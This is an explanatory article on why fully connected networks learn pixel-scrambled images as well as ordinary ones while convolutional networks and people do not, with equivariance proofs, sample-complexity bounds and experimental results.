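# How neural networks and people learn from scrambled and unnatural images, and what inductive bias explains

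## What a scrambled image can reveal about a learner

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. After training on enough labelled pictures, it can sort new ones into categories. Some networks learn to do this just as well when researchers shuffle the pixels, as long as every picture is shuffled in the same way. People who look at the shuffled pictures see noise. The usual explanation is that people and networks have different inductive biases. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same examples equally well.

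MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits, stores each digit as a 28 by 28 grid of pixels, or 784 brightness values. A permutation is a list that gives each of the 784 positions a new one. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, writes this list as two rows of numbers, with old positions above and new ones below. In his example, pixel 1 moves to position 4 and pixel 2 to position 5. Before the permutation, a handwritten 5 has a bar, a short upright and a bowl. Afterwards, the same grey values are scattered across the image like static, and a person cannot tell whether it was a 5 or an 8.

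The permutation loses no information, since anyone who has the list can reverse it and recover the 5 exactly. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) uses this fact in an experiment on networks that remove noise from pictures. One network learned from 100,000 photographs of faces, all scrambled by the same permutation. The best possible noise remover would do equally well on scrambled and ordinary faces, because it could unscramble a picture, clean it and scramble it again. But this network did much worse than one that learned from ordinary faces. The scrambled pictures contained the same information as the ordinary ones, so the shortfall must come from the learner.

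Lopez-Paz's machine learning thesis, *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), is an early scholarly source on how people and networks differ in learning from scrambled images. People can easily tell fives from eights by how the strokes and parts are arranged, but find it "much more difficult" once a fixed random permutation has scrambled the pixels. Methods that ignore the order of their inputs treat the two versions as equivalent. Lopez-Paz considers this a weakness because these methods search for patterns among all possible images, including noise, when they could concentrate on the far smaller set that looks natural to a person.

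### Fixed and fresh permutations

The 5 went through a fixed permutation, which is one random rearrangement of pixel positions applied to every training and test image. A fresh permutation is a new random rearrangement for each image. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used both, under the easily confused names "shuffled pixels" (fixed) and "random pixels" (fresh).

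Under a fixed permutation, a learner can still use the position of ink to identify a digit. If most 5s have ink near the top left corner, most scrambled 5s have ink wherever the permutation moves that corner. Local patterns such as edges disappear, as Ivan observes, but images of the same class still resemble one another and differ from images of other classes. If each image gets a fresh permutation, the learner can no longer use position. Only the set of pixel values stays the same, so the learner can work out how much ink the writer used and very little else.

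The gap between fixed and fresh permutations is large in practice. *Position* (2025), a paper on measures of generalisation, reports results for one network on 10,000 MNIST digits. The network's error rate was around 2 percent on ordinary digits, around 5 percent under a fixed permutation and around 45 percent under fresh ones. A claim that networks can or cannot learn from "shuffled pixels" therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of shuffling.

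### Recognition tests and learning tests

A recognition test measures how well an already trained person or network recognises altered images without further training on them. *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently* (2022) uses this kind of test to compare how people and networks recognise objects in distorted images. In one distortion, each pixel moves with a set probability, and at a probability of 1 the image looks like random noise. In another, square blocks of the image swap positions.

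In a learning test, people and networks train on the same new material, and researchers compare their progress. The two kinds of test are easy to confuse in the case of the scrambled 5. The network that classifies scrambled digits well has trained on thousands of labeled examples, while the person who sees only static has trained on none, so comparing them sets a trained learner against an untrained one.

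If a person and a network trained on ordinary digits were both tested on scrambled ones, both would probably fail. The network's weights fit ink at particular positions, and scrambling moves the ink, so the network can't be expected to do much better than guessing. To find out whether people and networks differ as learners, one would have to give people scrambled digits, tell them the right answers and track how they improve. Lopez-Paz uses "much more difficult" as an illustration and does not specify which test he means.

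Even a test of learning does not start networks and people from the same point, because a network usually begins with random weights, while an adult has decades of visual experience.

### Why every learner needs a bias

A row of three pixels, each black or white, can make eight different pictures. A teacher labels four of them, and the learner has to work out the labels for the other four. The table shows three rules that agree with all four of the teacher's labels.

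| Picture | Teacher's label | Left pixel is black | At least two are black | Two black pixels touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □□□ | no | no | no | no |
| □□■ | no | no | no | no |
| ■■□ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ■■■ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ■□□ | none | yes | no | no |
| □■□ | none | no | no | no |
| ■□■ | none | yes | yes | no |
| □■■ | none | no | yes | yes |

The examples don't show which of these rules is true. Each of the four unlabelled pictures could be a yes or a no, so sixteen rules fit in all, and for any unlabelled picture eight of them give yes and eight give no. If all sixteen are equally likely to be true, every way of guessing is right half the time. The no-free-lunch theorems are based on this idea. One of them, as summarised in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), is that every learner averages 50 percent accuracy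 on unseen examples across all possible two-way classification problems. A learner does better only if it favours some rules and those rules are more likely to be true.

The same table shows how scrambling interacts with bias. If we swap the middle and right pixels in every picture, the rules about the left pixel and about counting black pixels still work. The counting rule would work even if each picture were scrambled differently. The rule about touching pixels fails, because ■■□ has become ■□■ but is still labelled yes. A learner biased towards rules about touching pixels now has to find a more awkward rule, while a learner without that bias is unaffected.

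Real problems differ greatly from problems drawn at random from all possible ones. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are highly compressible, meaning that a short program can reproduce them, and that neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns. In one experiment, they took tables of data with no spatial structure, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, and laid them out as images. Networks designed for vision still generalised on these data. A vision network therefore has a broad bias towards simple rules in addition to its spatial biases, and scrambling the pixels need not remove both.

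The theorems apply to people too. *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) describes the human brain as extremely restricted in the high-dimensional functions it can learn, even though it looks general-purpose. The paper repeats a thought experiment about the optic nerve, whose millions of fibres connect the eye to the brain. If every possible wiring order were equally likely, the genome would have too few bits to specify the right one, and a lifetime would be too short to learn it. Development must therefore favour some wirings. It favours those that keep neighbouring points of the retina together, which chemical gradients can arrange quite simply.

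### Neighbouring pixels

That wiring is useful because adjacent pixels in a natural image usually show the same surface under the same light, so their values tend to rise and fall together. This correlation weakens with distance. Locality is the assumption that nearby pixels are more informative about each other than distant ones. A fixed permutation preserves the correlations but moves the correlated pixels apart.

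This makes the original layout recoverable, even without the list. In *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images*, Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues (2007) asked whether a learner could discover the layout of pixels given in an unknown fixed order. Their method computes the correlation ρ between every pair of pixels across the image collection. It uses the absolute value because neighboring pixels on opposite sides of an edge may have a strong negative correlation. It then converts this value into a distance, √(−log|ρ|), which is zero for a perfect correlation. A standard algorithm called Isomap places the pixels on a plane so that they fit these distances as well as possible. With photographs of objects reduced to 27 by 27 pixels, 250 images gave a reasonable map and 2,000 gave a very good one, correct up to rotation.

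The result weakens the claim that a lifetime is too short, at least for images of about a thousand pixels, but a learner still needs a bias. Le Roux and colleagues built the locality assumption into their method by having it look for two dimensions and put correlated pixels side by side. The optic nerve has the same assumption built into its wiring. If each image were scrambled differently, the method could not recover the layout, because every pair of positions would show the same correlation.

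### How three kinds of network use pixel position

In a fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron, every unit receives every output of the layer before. A unit in the first layer multiplies each of the 784 pixel values by its own weight and adds up the results. Training begins from random weights, drawn in the same way for every pixel, so nothing marks two pixels as neighbours. LeCun et al. (1998) listed this as a deficiency in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, noting that the pixels can be presented in any fixed order without affecting the outcome of training. Mathematicians have since proved versions of this claim.

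A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image. In LeNet-5, the digit reader that LeCun et al. describe, each first-layer unit takes input from a window of 5 by 5 pixels. All the units for a given filter share 25 weights and a constant, so the layer's six filters need only 156 adjustable numbers for 122,304 connections. The small window builds in locality. Using the same filter everywhere, called weight sharing, builds in a separate assumption, that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. Both are architectural priors, which are inductive biases built into a learner's wiring before it sees any data. After a fixed permutation of the pixels, each window holds a different mix of 25 pixels from all over the digit. The network can still learn something, because later layers combine information from the whole image, but the permutation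 has destroyed the edges that its first layers would normally detect.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to which. In the original design, described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a patch typically measures 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a learned code for its position. At the start of training, these codes contain no information about the two-dimensional layout, and any patch can use information from any other. Shuffling whole patches the same way in every image should therefore make no difference to the network. Shuffling pixels across patches does make a difference, because the network processes the pixels of each patch together from the first step. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) removed this grouping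 of neighbouring pixels, the last built-in locality in the design, by shrinking each patch to a single pixel. The network still learned ordinary images well, and it still shared its weights across positions.

### The explanatory gap

Saying that convolutional networks have a better inductive bias for images than fully connected ones does not by itself explain why their results differ. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) point out in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient Than Fully-Connected Nets?* that practitioners had long made this claim, but no one had made it mathematically rigorous. An explanation has to identify which assumption the learner makes, whether that assumption comes from the wiring, the learning rule or earlier experience, and how it produces the difference that the experimenters measured.

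Identifying which assumption explains a learner's drop in accuracy on scrambled images is harder than it looks, because a fixed permutation violates several at once. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that scrambling pixels harms a patch-based transformer partly by making weight sharing useless, in addition to removing locality. If so, the drop in accuracy doesn't measure the effect of losing locality alone.

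Knowing what a network can represent is not enough to locate its inductive bias. Li and colleagues note that a wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one by setting the unneeded weights to zero and sharing the rest across positions. Standard training does not produce those weights, so the bias lies in the combination of architecture and learning rule. Zhang and colleagues found a related result when they trained standard image networks on random labels. The networks memorised the training set but scored no better than chance on new images. Because these networks have enough capacity to memorise random labels, limited capacity cannot explain why they do well on new images after training on real labels.

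An answer to the third question must give a measured quantity, often sample complexity, which is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. A rough answer exists for the convolutional network. Its filters see only small windows, so they miss correlations that the permutation has spread across the image, and the network needs more examples or makes more errors. Not even a rough answer exists for the person looking at the scrambled 5. Human vision plausibly relies on locality, but this could come from the wiring between eye and brain, from the way people learn, or from a lifetime of looking at unscrambled things. A failure to read the digit at first sight is equally consistent with all three.

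## Mathematical results on learners that ignore pixel order

A symmetry in how fully connected networks train explains exactly why they learn scrambled images as well as ordinary ones. Because of this symmetry, they also need far more examples than convolutional networks on some tasks, and several theorems quantify the difference.

### Equivariant learning algorithms

A learning algorithm A takes labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and returns a predictor, which is a rule that gives a label for any new input x. Let g be a transformation of the inputs, such as a fixed permutation of the pixels. Li and colleagues call A equivariant under a group of transformations if, for every g in the group, every training set and every test input,

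A(g(x₁), y₁; …; g(xₙ), yₙ)(g(x)) = A(x₁, y₁; …; xₙ, yₙ)(x).

On the left side of the equation, the learner trains on scrambled images and then labels a scrambled test image. On the right side, all the images are ordinary. Training starts from random weights, so each side is random, and the equals sign means the two sides have the same probability distribution.

Equivariance in this sense is a property of a training procedure. Abbe and Boix-Adserà, in *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022), warn against confusing it with the equivariance of an architecture, where transforming the input transforms the output in the same way for any weights. A fully connected network trained on ordinary digits may fail on scrambled ones, but it would have learned the scrambled digits equally well if it had trained on them from the start.

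### One training step by hand

For example, a single unit with three inputs starts with weights (0.1, 0.2, −0.1). The input is (1, 0, 2) and the target is 1. The prediction is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.1 × 2 = −0.1, which is 1.1 too low.

Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. If the error is half the squared difference between prediction and target, the gradient for a weight is that difference multiplied by the input at the same position. With a step size of 0.1, the three weights go up by 0.11, 0 and 0.22.

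Suppose we shift every input one place to the right, moving the last one to the front, and shift the starting weights the same way.

| | Original order | Shifted order |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | (0.1, 0.2, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1, 0.2) |
| Input | (1, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Prediction | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Gradient | (−1.1, 0, −2.2) | (−2.2, −1.1, 0) |
| Weights after one step | (0.21, 0.2, 0.12) | (0.12, 0.21, 0.2) |
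| Prediction after one step | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The predictions agree before and after the step, and the new weights are the same apart from the shift.

The match depends on shifting the starting weights too, which nobody does in practice. With the original weights, the shifted input would give a prediction of 0.4, and training would proceed differently. But a standard random start draws every weight independently from the same distribution, so (−0.1, 0.1, 0.2) is as likely as (0.1, 0.2, −0.1). For every training run on ordinary inputs, there is therefore an equally likely run on shifted inputs that makes the same predictions.

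### The proof for networks of any depth

Let W be the matrix of first-layer weights in a fully connected network, with one row per unit and one column per pixel. The first layer computes Wx from an image x, and the rest of the network depends on the image only through Wx. Let P be the matrix that applies a fixed permutation, so that the scrambled image is Px. Now suppose a twin network trains on the scrambled images. Its first-layer weights start at WPᵀ, which is W with its columns permuted to match the scrambled pixels, and all its other weights start at the same values as in the original network.

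The twin's first layer computes WPᵀPx. Since Pᵀ undoes P, this equals Wx, and the two networks make the same prediction with the same error.

Their weights also change in matching ways. Let δ be the list of numbers that measure how strongly the error responds to each first-layer sum. The gradient for the original first layer is δxᵀ, and the gradient for the twin's is δ(Px)ᵀ = δxᵀPᵀ. After a step of size η, the twin's weights are

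WPᵀ − ηδxᵀPᵀ = (W − ηδxᵀ)Pᵀ.

These are the original network's new weights with their columns permuted. The later layers receive identical values in both networks, so they change identically. The two networks therefore still match after the first step and, by induction, after every later step. Because the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, WPᵀ is as likely a starting point as W. Training on scrambled images therefore produces the same distribution of predictions as training on ordinary ones.

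*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) gives this argument as a thought experiment. Li and colleagues, who build on work by Andrew Ng from 2004, prove a general version. It holds for any depth, width and activation function, including with momentum, batch normalisation, learning-rate schedules and the usual penalties on large weights. It fails if some part of the procedure uses the pixel layout, for instance by adding copies of each training image shifted by one pixel.

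The network is therefore equally accurate on scrambled images because it never used the layout of the ordinary ones. It does not work out the permutation or adapt to a strange format. Its expected accuracy on ordinary 784-pixel digit images is the same as on every scrambled version, and the number of possible versions is 1,931 digits long. Measured accuracies agree with this prediction.

The trained weights may still look spatially organised. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Ingrosso and Goldt in which the statistics of the inputs caused localised filters to emerge in fully connected networks. The theorem implies that on scrambled inputs the same filters would emerge with the same probability, but with their pixels scattered over the grid. Such a network can learn which pixels vary together, but it has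 no information about which are adjacent.

### Rotations of the input space

An image with 784 pixels is a point in a space with 784 axes, one for each pixel. An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects this space about its origin and leaves all distances between points unchanged. Turning a photograph on its side only rearranges the pixels, but a general rotation of the input space mixes their values. For an image with two pixel values, a and b, a 45-degree rotation replaces them with (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2.

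The proof above also works for these transformations. An orthogonal matrix U satisfies UᵀU = I, just as a permutation matrix does, so the algebra of each gradient step is the same. However, the distribution of the random initial weights must now be unchanged by rotation, not only by permutation. Independent Gaussian weights (drawn from a bell curve centred on zero) meet this condition because their joint probability depends only on the sum of their squares, which rotation preserves. Independent weights drawn uniformly from an interval do not meet it, although permutation leaves their distribution unchanged. Gradient descent from a Gaussian start would therefore learn equally well if one of these transformations replaced every pixel with a blend of all of them.

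Adam and AdaGrad, two popular variants of gradient descent, lose this larger symmetry because they rescale each weight's step according to that weight's past gradients. For example, a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient keeps the permutation symmetry but not the rotation symmetry. If the gradient for two weights is (3, −1), the step is proportional to (1, −1). Swapping the two inputs gives the gradient (−1, 3) and the step (−1, 1), which is the old step swapped. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees gives a gradient of about (2.8, 1.4) and the step (1, 1), whereas rotating the old step would give about (1.4, 0).

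The choice of optimizer can change what a network learns. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, studied a small network that separates clusters of points in a plane, where the best boundary between the two classes is bent. Adam and its sign-only version found a bent boundary, while plain gradient descent found a straight one. When the data were rotated by less than 6 degrees, Adam also produced a straight boundary, and it was worse than gradient descent's. Their proof covers the sign-only version, and their experiments show the same behaviour in Adam. For scrambled pixels, the choice between these methods does not affect equivariance, but some of the bounds below apply only to plain gradient descent.

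### What a network can represent and what training finds

A wide fully connected network can imitate any convolutional network, so a proof that it needs more examples cannot rest only on what it can represent. Lahoti and colleagues point out that an unrestricted training procedure could carry out this imitation and would then need no more examples than the convolutional network does. The proof therefore has to use some property of the training procedure. Equivariance is one such property, and mathematicians can establish it without following the details of training.

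The starting weights matter as much as the update rule. Abbe and Boix-Adserà cite an earlier result that gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm if the network and its initial weights are designed carefully enough. The theorem would also not apply to a fully connected network whose first layer started out as a set of convolutional filters, because permuting the columns of that layer's weight matrix would give initial weights that the procedure never produces. This initialization would change the network's inductive bias without changing which functions it could represent.

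### The price of ignoring pixel order

If an equivariant learner can learn a task from n examples, it can also learn every transformed version of that task from n examples. It therefore needs at least as many examples as the best possible learner that knows the task only up to an unknown transformation. Every lower bound by Li and colleagues uses some form of this idea.

Their simplest task for permutations resembles the rule about touching pixels in the three-pixel example. An image is a ring of d pixels, all black except two. In one class the white pixels are adjacent, and in the other one black pixel separates them. Suppose the white pixels of a test image are numbers 5 and 6, and pixels 6 and 7 are black in every training image. Swapping positions 6 and 7 leaves the training images unchanged but turns the test image into one with white pixels at 5 and 7, which belongs to the other class.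 A permutation-equivariant learner must treat the two test images alike, so it does no better than chance on them.

With d/10 training images, at most a fifth of the positions have been white in any of them. The learner can then only guess on at least three in five test images, so it gets at least 30 percent of all test images wrong. Li and colleagues prove that any permutation-equivariant learner needs at least d/10 examples to bring its expected error down to 25 percent. The theorem covers fully connected networks trained with Adam or plain gradient descent.

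A convolutional network can learn to solve the task perfectly, with probability 1 − δ, from log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples, because a filter that tells the two patterns apart in one place does so everywhere. For a ring of 784 pixels and a success probability of 7/8, that is 5 examples. A fully connected network needs at least 79 examples even to reach an error of one in eight with the same probability. The figure for the convolutional network assumes that training finds the best fit to the examples, which gradient descent might not do.

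### The price of ignoring the pixel axes

The best-known result in the same paper concerns rotations. Each input has 2d numbers, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, and the label indicates whether the first d or the last d have the larger sum of squares. An orthogonally equivariant learner needs on the order of d² examples to reach a certain fixed accuracy. The number of examples a two-layer convolutional network needs depends on the accuracy but not on d.

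The proof counts the rotated versions of the task. The inputs come from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, so rotating them changes only the labelling rule. The rotated rules include every rule that gives the sign of uᵀUv, where u and v are the two halves of the input, each containing d numbers, and U is any d × d orthogonal matrix. Such a matrix has d(d − 1)/2 free angles, or 76,636 for an input of 784 numbers. The number of clearly different rules therefore grows exponentially with d². Each label supplies at most one bit of information, so a learner needs on the order of d² labels to identify the right rule. The convolutional network in the comparison has so few effective weights that a few examples are enough to determine them.

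Earlier arguments in Ng's style showed that each training procedure has some hard task, but they did not rule out that a different learning rate or penalty would make that task easy. Using Gaussian inputs, Li and colleagues identified one task that is hard for every orthogonally equivariant procedure.

Most of the d² examples are needed because the learner does not know which directions in the input space are pixels, not because it ignores the order of the pixels. There are (2d)! ways to permute the inputs, and a learner that works by eliminating wrong candidates needs on the order of log((2d)!) examples, or roughly d log d. Fully connected networks trained by plain gradient descent need the additional examples, but the theorem does not apply to those trained with Adam.

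A related theorem concerns learning to predict a weighted sum of the squares of d Gaussian inputs. To reduce the squared error to a fraction ε of the error from always answering zero, an orthogonally equivariant learner needs at least d(d + 1)/2 − εd(d + 2)/2 examples, while a convolutional network needs at most d. With 784 inputs and ε = 0.1, the equivariant learner needs at least 276,909 examples and the convolutional network at most 784. The equivariant learner needs more because, after an unknown rotation, a weighted sum of squares can include the product of any two inputs, so it has d(d + 1)/2 coefficients to determine instead of d.

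The equivariance theorem holds for any set of images, but the d² bounds need inputs whose distribution is unchanged by rotation, and photographs do not meet this condition. Li and colleagues still found a sizeable gap when they applied a similar labelling rule to real photographs, but that rule compares the strength of two colour channels, regardless of what the photographs show.

### Separate prices for locality and weight sharing

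A convolutional network differs from a fully connected one in both locality and weight sharing, so comparing the two cannot show which property reduces the number of training examples needed. A locally connected network has locality without weight sharing. Each unit takes input from a small window, as in a convolutional network, but every position has its own weights.

Wang and Wu, in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2023), compared fully connected, locally connected and convolutional networks on one task. An input has 4d Gaussian numbers, grouped into neighbouring pairs. The rule to be learned takes the difference of squares within each pair, adds up these differences separately for the two halves of the input, and multiplies the two sums. With noisy labels, a fully connected network trained by gradient descent needs at least on the order of d² examples.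 Locality reduces this to about d in a locally connected network, and adding weight sharing reduces it to at most about (log d)² in a convolutional network.

The proof again measures how much each network has to learn from data. Swapping the two numbers in a pair reverses the sign of that pair's contribution. A locally connected network has separate weights for each pair, and its random initialization treats both numbers in a pair the same way. Its training is therefore equivariant under every such swap, and it must learn 2d signs separately. A convolutional network shares weights across pairs, so learning the sign for one pair determines it for the others. A fully connected network's training is equivariant under the whole group of rotations, which has on the order of d² degrees of freedom.

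The lower bounds in this comparison hold for networks trained by gradient descent (or Adam, for the locally connected network), but the upper bounds assume a network that minimises a penalised error exactly. Gradient descent may not find that minimum.

Lahoti and colleagues closed this gap. They also objected that the tasks of Li and colleagues and of Wang and Wu are difficult because of interactions between two halves of the input, whereas the label of a cat photograph depends on a local pattern that can appear anywhere against an irrelevant background. Their own task divides an image into k patches of m pixels each. One randomly chosen patch contains a fixed signal, with its sign either kept or reversed, and everything else is noise. The learner has to report the sign. Their upper bounds hold for a form of gradient descent that is itself equivariant.

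The table gives the order of the number of examples in each result, leaving out constants, noise levels and most logarithmic factors.

| Task | Fully connected | Locally connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which half has the larger sum of squares (2d inputs) | at least d² | no bound given | constant |
| Product of two sums of paired differences (4d inputs) | at least d² | about d | at most (log d)² |
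| Signal in one of k patches of m pixels | at least k²m | between km and k(k + m) | at most k + m |

If a 28 by 28 image consists of 49 patches of 16 pixels, the expressions in the last row come to 38,416 for the fully connected network, between 784 and 3,185 for the locally connected one, and 65 for the convolutional one. These numbers show how the requirements scale, but they do not predict actual training set sizes, because the theorems do not specify the constants. The fully connected network's requirement includes one factor of k because it must learn which pixels form a patch, and another because it must learn the signal separately in every patch. Locality removes the first factor and weight sharing removes the second.

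The value of each bias depends on the task. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) studied labels that depend on a short run of consecutive pixels. Convolutional and locally connected networks both learn this task efficiently, so weight sharing brings no benefit. Lahoti and colleagues observe that the task does not require the learner to recognise a pattern wherever it appears.

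Part of the benefit of weight sharing may also come simply from having fewer independent weights, a reason unrelated to images. Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, bounded the error on new data for whole classes of small networks, regardless of how they are trained. Some weight-sharing schemes that match no symmetry of the input had bounds similar to those of schemes that do. Local filters also improved the bounds, but they restrict what the network can represent.

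### Correlated positions

Most of these theorems assume that the values at different input positions vary independently. But nearby pixels in natural images are strongly correlated, and Mori and Weber found that correlation can reverse the advantage of weight sharing.

In Mori and Weber's model, an input has P positions with D numbers at each, and a fixed convolutional network supplies the correct answers. A convolutional and a locally connected network then learn to reproduce these answers, using each example once. For very large D, Mori and Weber derived equations that describe training exactly. When the positions are independent, the two networks follow the same path, but the convolutional one moves along it exactly P times as fast. Each example updates the convolutional network's single filter once for every position, while each filter in the locally connected network learns only from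 its own position.

They isolated the effect of locality by changing the size of the convolutional network's filter. Learning takes on the order of D examples when the filter is the same size as the one that generated the answers, and on the order of D log D when it is larger, because the network must first learn where in its window the smaller filter belongs. This result comes from solving the equations numerically.

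When the positions are correlated and the labels are noisy, a convolutional network's mistakes are similar at all positions and add up, while a locally connected network's mistakes are independent and partly cancel. With six positions, a correlation of 0.5 and the same small learning rate for both networks, the convolutional network's remaining error is about 3.2 times that of the locally connected one, according to the formulas. With the best learning rate for each, the locally connected network does better in short training runs and the convolutional one in long runs. In the model, every pair of positions has the same correlation, but in photographs correlation weakens with distance, so the size of the effect on real images is unknown.

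### Rules that symmetric learners cannot find

For some rules the price of symmetry is so high that training fails altogether. Abbe and Boix-Adserà developed a general method for identifying them. It takes a target rule f, transforms it by a random member g of the symmetry group, and measures how well a single fixed function h can match the result:

C = max over h of the average over g of [average over x of f(g(x))h(x)]²,

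where h has unit size. They call C the alignment. If it is tiny, no single function resembles more than a small share of the transformed rules, and the gradient gives almost no indication of which one is correct. Suppose that training takes k steps of size η, with gradients capped at R and random noise of size τ added to each step. The probability that it improves on a trivial guess by more than ε is then at most ηR√(kC)/(2τ) + C/ε.

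Suppose images have 20 pixels, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of ten particular pixels. Permuting the pixels can turn this rule into the product of any ten pixels. There are 184,756 such rules, all uncorrelated with one another, so C is 1/184,756. With 40 pixels and a product of twenty, C is about 1 in 138 billion. A learner that ignores pixel order has to find the right rule among all of these, and trying a wrong one doesn't show which of the others is right.

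Using this method, Abbe and Boix-Adserà worked out which functions of ±1 pixels a fully connected network can learn even slightly when trained by noisy gradient descent from random weights that favour neither sign. The function must correlate noticeably with the product of a few pixels, or of nearly all of them. Two layers are enough for every such function, so adding layers does not make any others learnable.

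They also showed that simple parts of a rule can help a network find the complicated parts. A permutation-equivariant network needs on the order of d³ training steps to learn x₁x₂x₃, the product of three of the d pixels. If the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the network no longer needs that many steps, because training can find the relevant pixels one at a time.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà name two weaknesses of the method. It requires noise in the gradients, which can itself hinder learning, and it requires data whose distribution has the same symmetry as the learner, which real data usually lack. For gradient descent without added noise, they proved a narrower result that depends on a standard assumption in cryptography. Fully connected networks cannot efficiently learn the sum of all the ±1 pixels modulo 8 from noisy examples. This sum is the same in any pixel order, so ignoring the order loses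 no information needed to compute it. The difficulty comes from another symmetry, in which reversing the signs of the same pixels in every image does not affect training.

Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, applied the framework to number theory. The Möbius function is 0 for a whole number divisible by the square of a prime. Otherwise it is +1 if the number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Pozdnyakov proved that fully connected networks with Gaussian initial weights cannot do meaningfully better than always answering 0 when given a number's digits or its remainders after division by many primes. The proof assumes noisy gradient descent of reasonable length and precision. It does not rule out success with a different representation of the numbers, a different kind of method or a procedure without the symmetry, but Pozdnyakov expects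 those to fail too.

### Learners without the symmetry

The equivariance proof does not apply to convolutional networks, because permuting the columns of a convolutional network's first-layer matrix does not produce another convolutional network. The matrix contains zeros outside each window and repeats the same few weights inside, and the permutation destroys this pattern. The proof therefore does not guarantee that a convolutional network will learn scrambled images as well as ordinary ones.

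Li and colleagues' proofs make any learning procedure permutation-equivariant by drawing a random permutation and applying it to all the training and test images before the procedure receives them. The bound for the ring of 784 pixels therefore also applies, on average over all permutations, to a convolutional network given scrambled images. The network can learn the ordinary task from 5 examples, but when the pixels are scrambled in an unknown way it needs at least 79, like any other learner. Scrambling thus removes its advantage over a fully connected network in this task.

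The argument depends only on the information in the examples, so the same minimum would apply to a person who had to learn the scrambled rings, though a person might be well above it. These theorems concern particular training procedures, mostly gradient descent from random weights, and do not describe how people learn. An adult's visual system does not start out symmetric, because of its wiring and experience.

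## Training networks on scrambled images

The equivariance theorem does not determine how much worse convolutional networks and vision transformers perform under a fixed permutation, so researchers have measured this by training them on scrambled images.

### Convolutional networks under a fixed permutation

Ivan trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one on three collections of small images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (grey pictures of clothes and shoes) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle). The convolutional network was a small version of VGG16, which has many layers of 3 by 3 filters followed by a few fully connected layers. The fully connected network consisted of only those final layers. Ivan trained each network once on ordinary images and once, from scratch, on images all scrambled by the same permutation. In the colour photographs, the permutation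 kept each pixel's red, green and blue values together.

| Test images correct (%) | Convolutional, ordinary | Convolutional, scrambled | Fully connected, ordinary | Fully connected, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

The fully connected network's scores hardly change, as the theorem predicts. On CIFAR-10 the convolutional network loses 31.6 points, slightly more than its advantage over the fully connected network on ordinary photographs. Its small windows and shared filters slightly hurt its performance on scrambled images, where it does worse than the fully connected network in all three collections. Ivan found that it stayed behind throughout training.

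The drop in accuracy depends heavily on the images. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a blank background, so the positions of the ink identify most of them even after scrambling. CIFAR-10 objects can be anywhere in the frame, against varied backgrounds. Results on scrambled digits are therefore a poor guide to results on scrambled photographs. The convolutional network still learns a good deal from them, since guessing would give only 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

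The convolutional network also makes similar mistakes on scrambled images. It still confuses cats and dogs most often and recognises ships and cars best. For each class, Ivan correlated the network's predictions on ordinary photographs with its predictions on scrambled ones. The correlation averaged 0.87 for the convolutional network and 0.95 for the fully connected one. The theorem implies that the fully connected networks trained on the two kinds of image differ only by chance, so 0.95 is a useful baseline, and 0.87 is fairly high by comparison. Both figures overstate how similar the mistakes are, though, because many of the predictions are correct, and correct predictions would produce a correlation between any two reasonably accurate networks.

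### Partial scrambling

Ivan also scrambled the CIFAR-10 photographs to varying degrees, in two ways. The first was to cut each 32 by 32 photograph into square tiles and shuffle them. One-pixel tiles give a full permutation, while a single 32 by 32 tile leaves the photograph unchanged. The convolutional network's accuracy fell as the tiles shrank, and was already considerably lower with sixteen tiles of 8 by 8 pixels. A 3 by 3 filter still detects ordinary edges inside such a tile, so the loss must come from false edges at the seams and from later layers, which combine regions that were not neighbours in the original photograph.

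The second method swapped each pixel with a randomly chosen one within a set distance. This keeps the photograph's rough arrangement and destroys the fine detail, whereas shuffling tiles does the opposite. Accuracy again fell quickly as the distance grew, until it reached the level for fully scrambled images.

Colour partly made up for the lost detail. Training on only one of the three colour channels lowered accuracy by about 2 points on ordinary photographs but by considerably more on locally scrambled ones. The scrambling keeps each pixel's three colour values together, so a network can still use the relation between them after losing the relation between neighbouring pixels.

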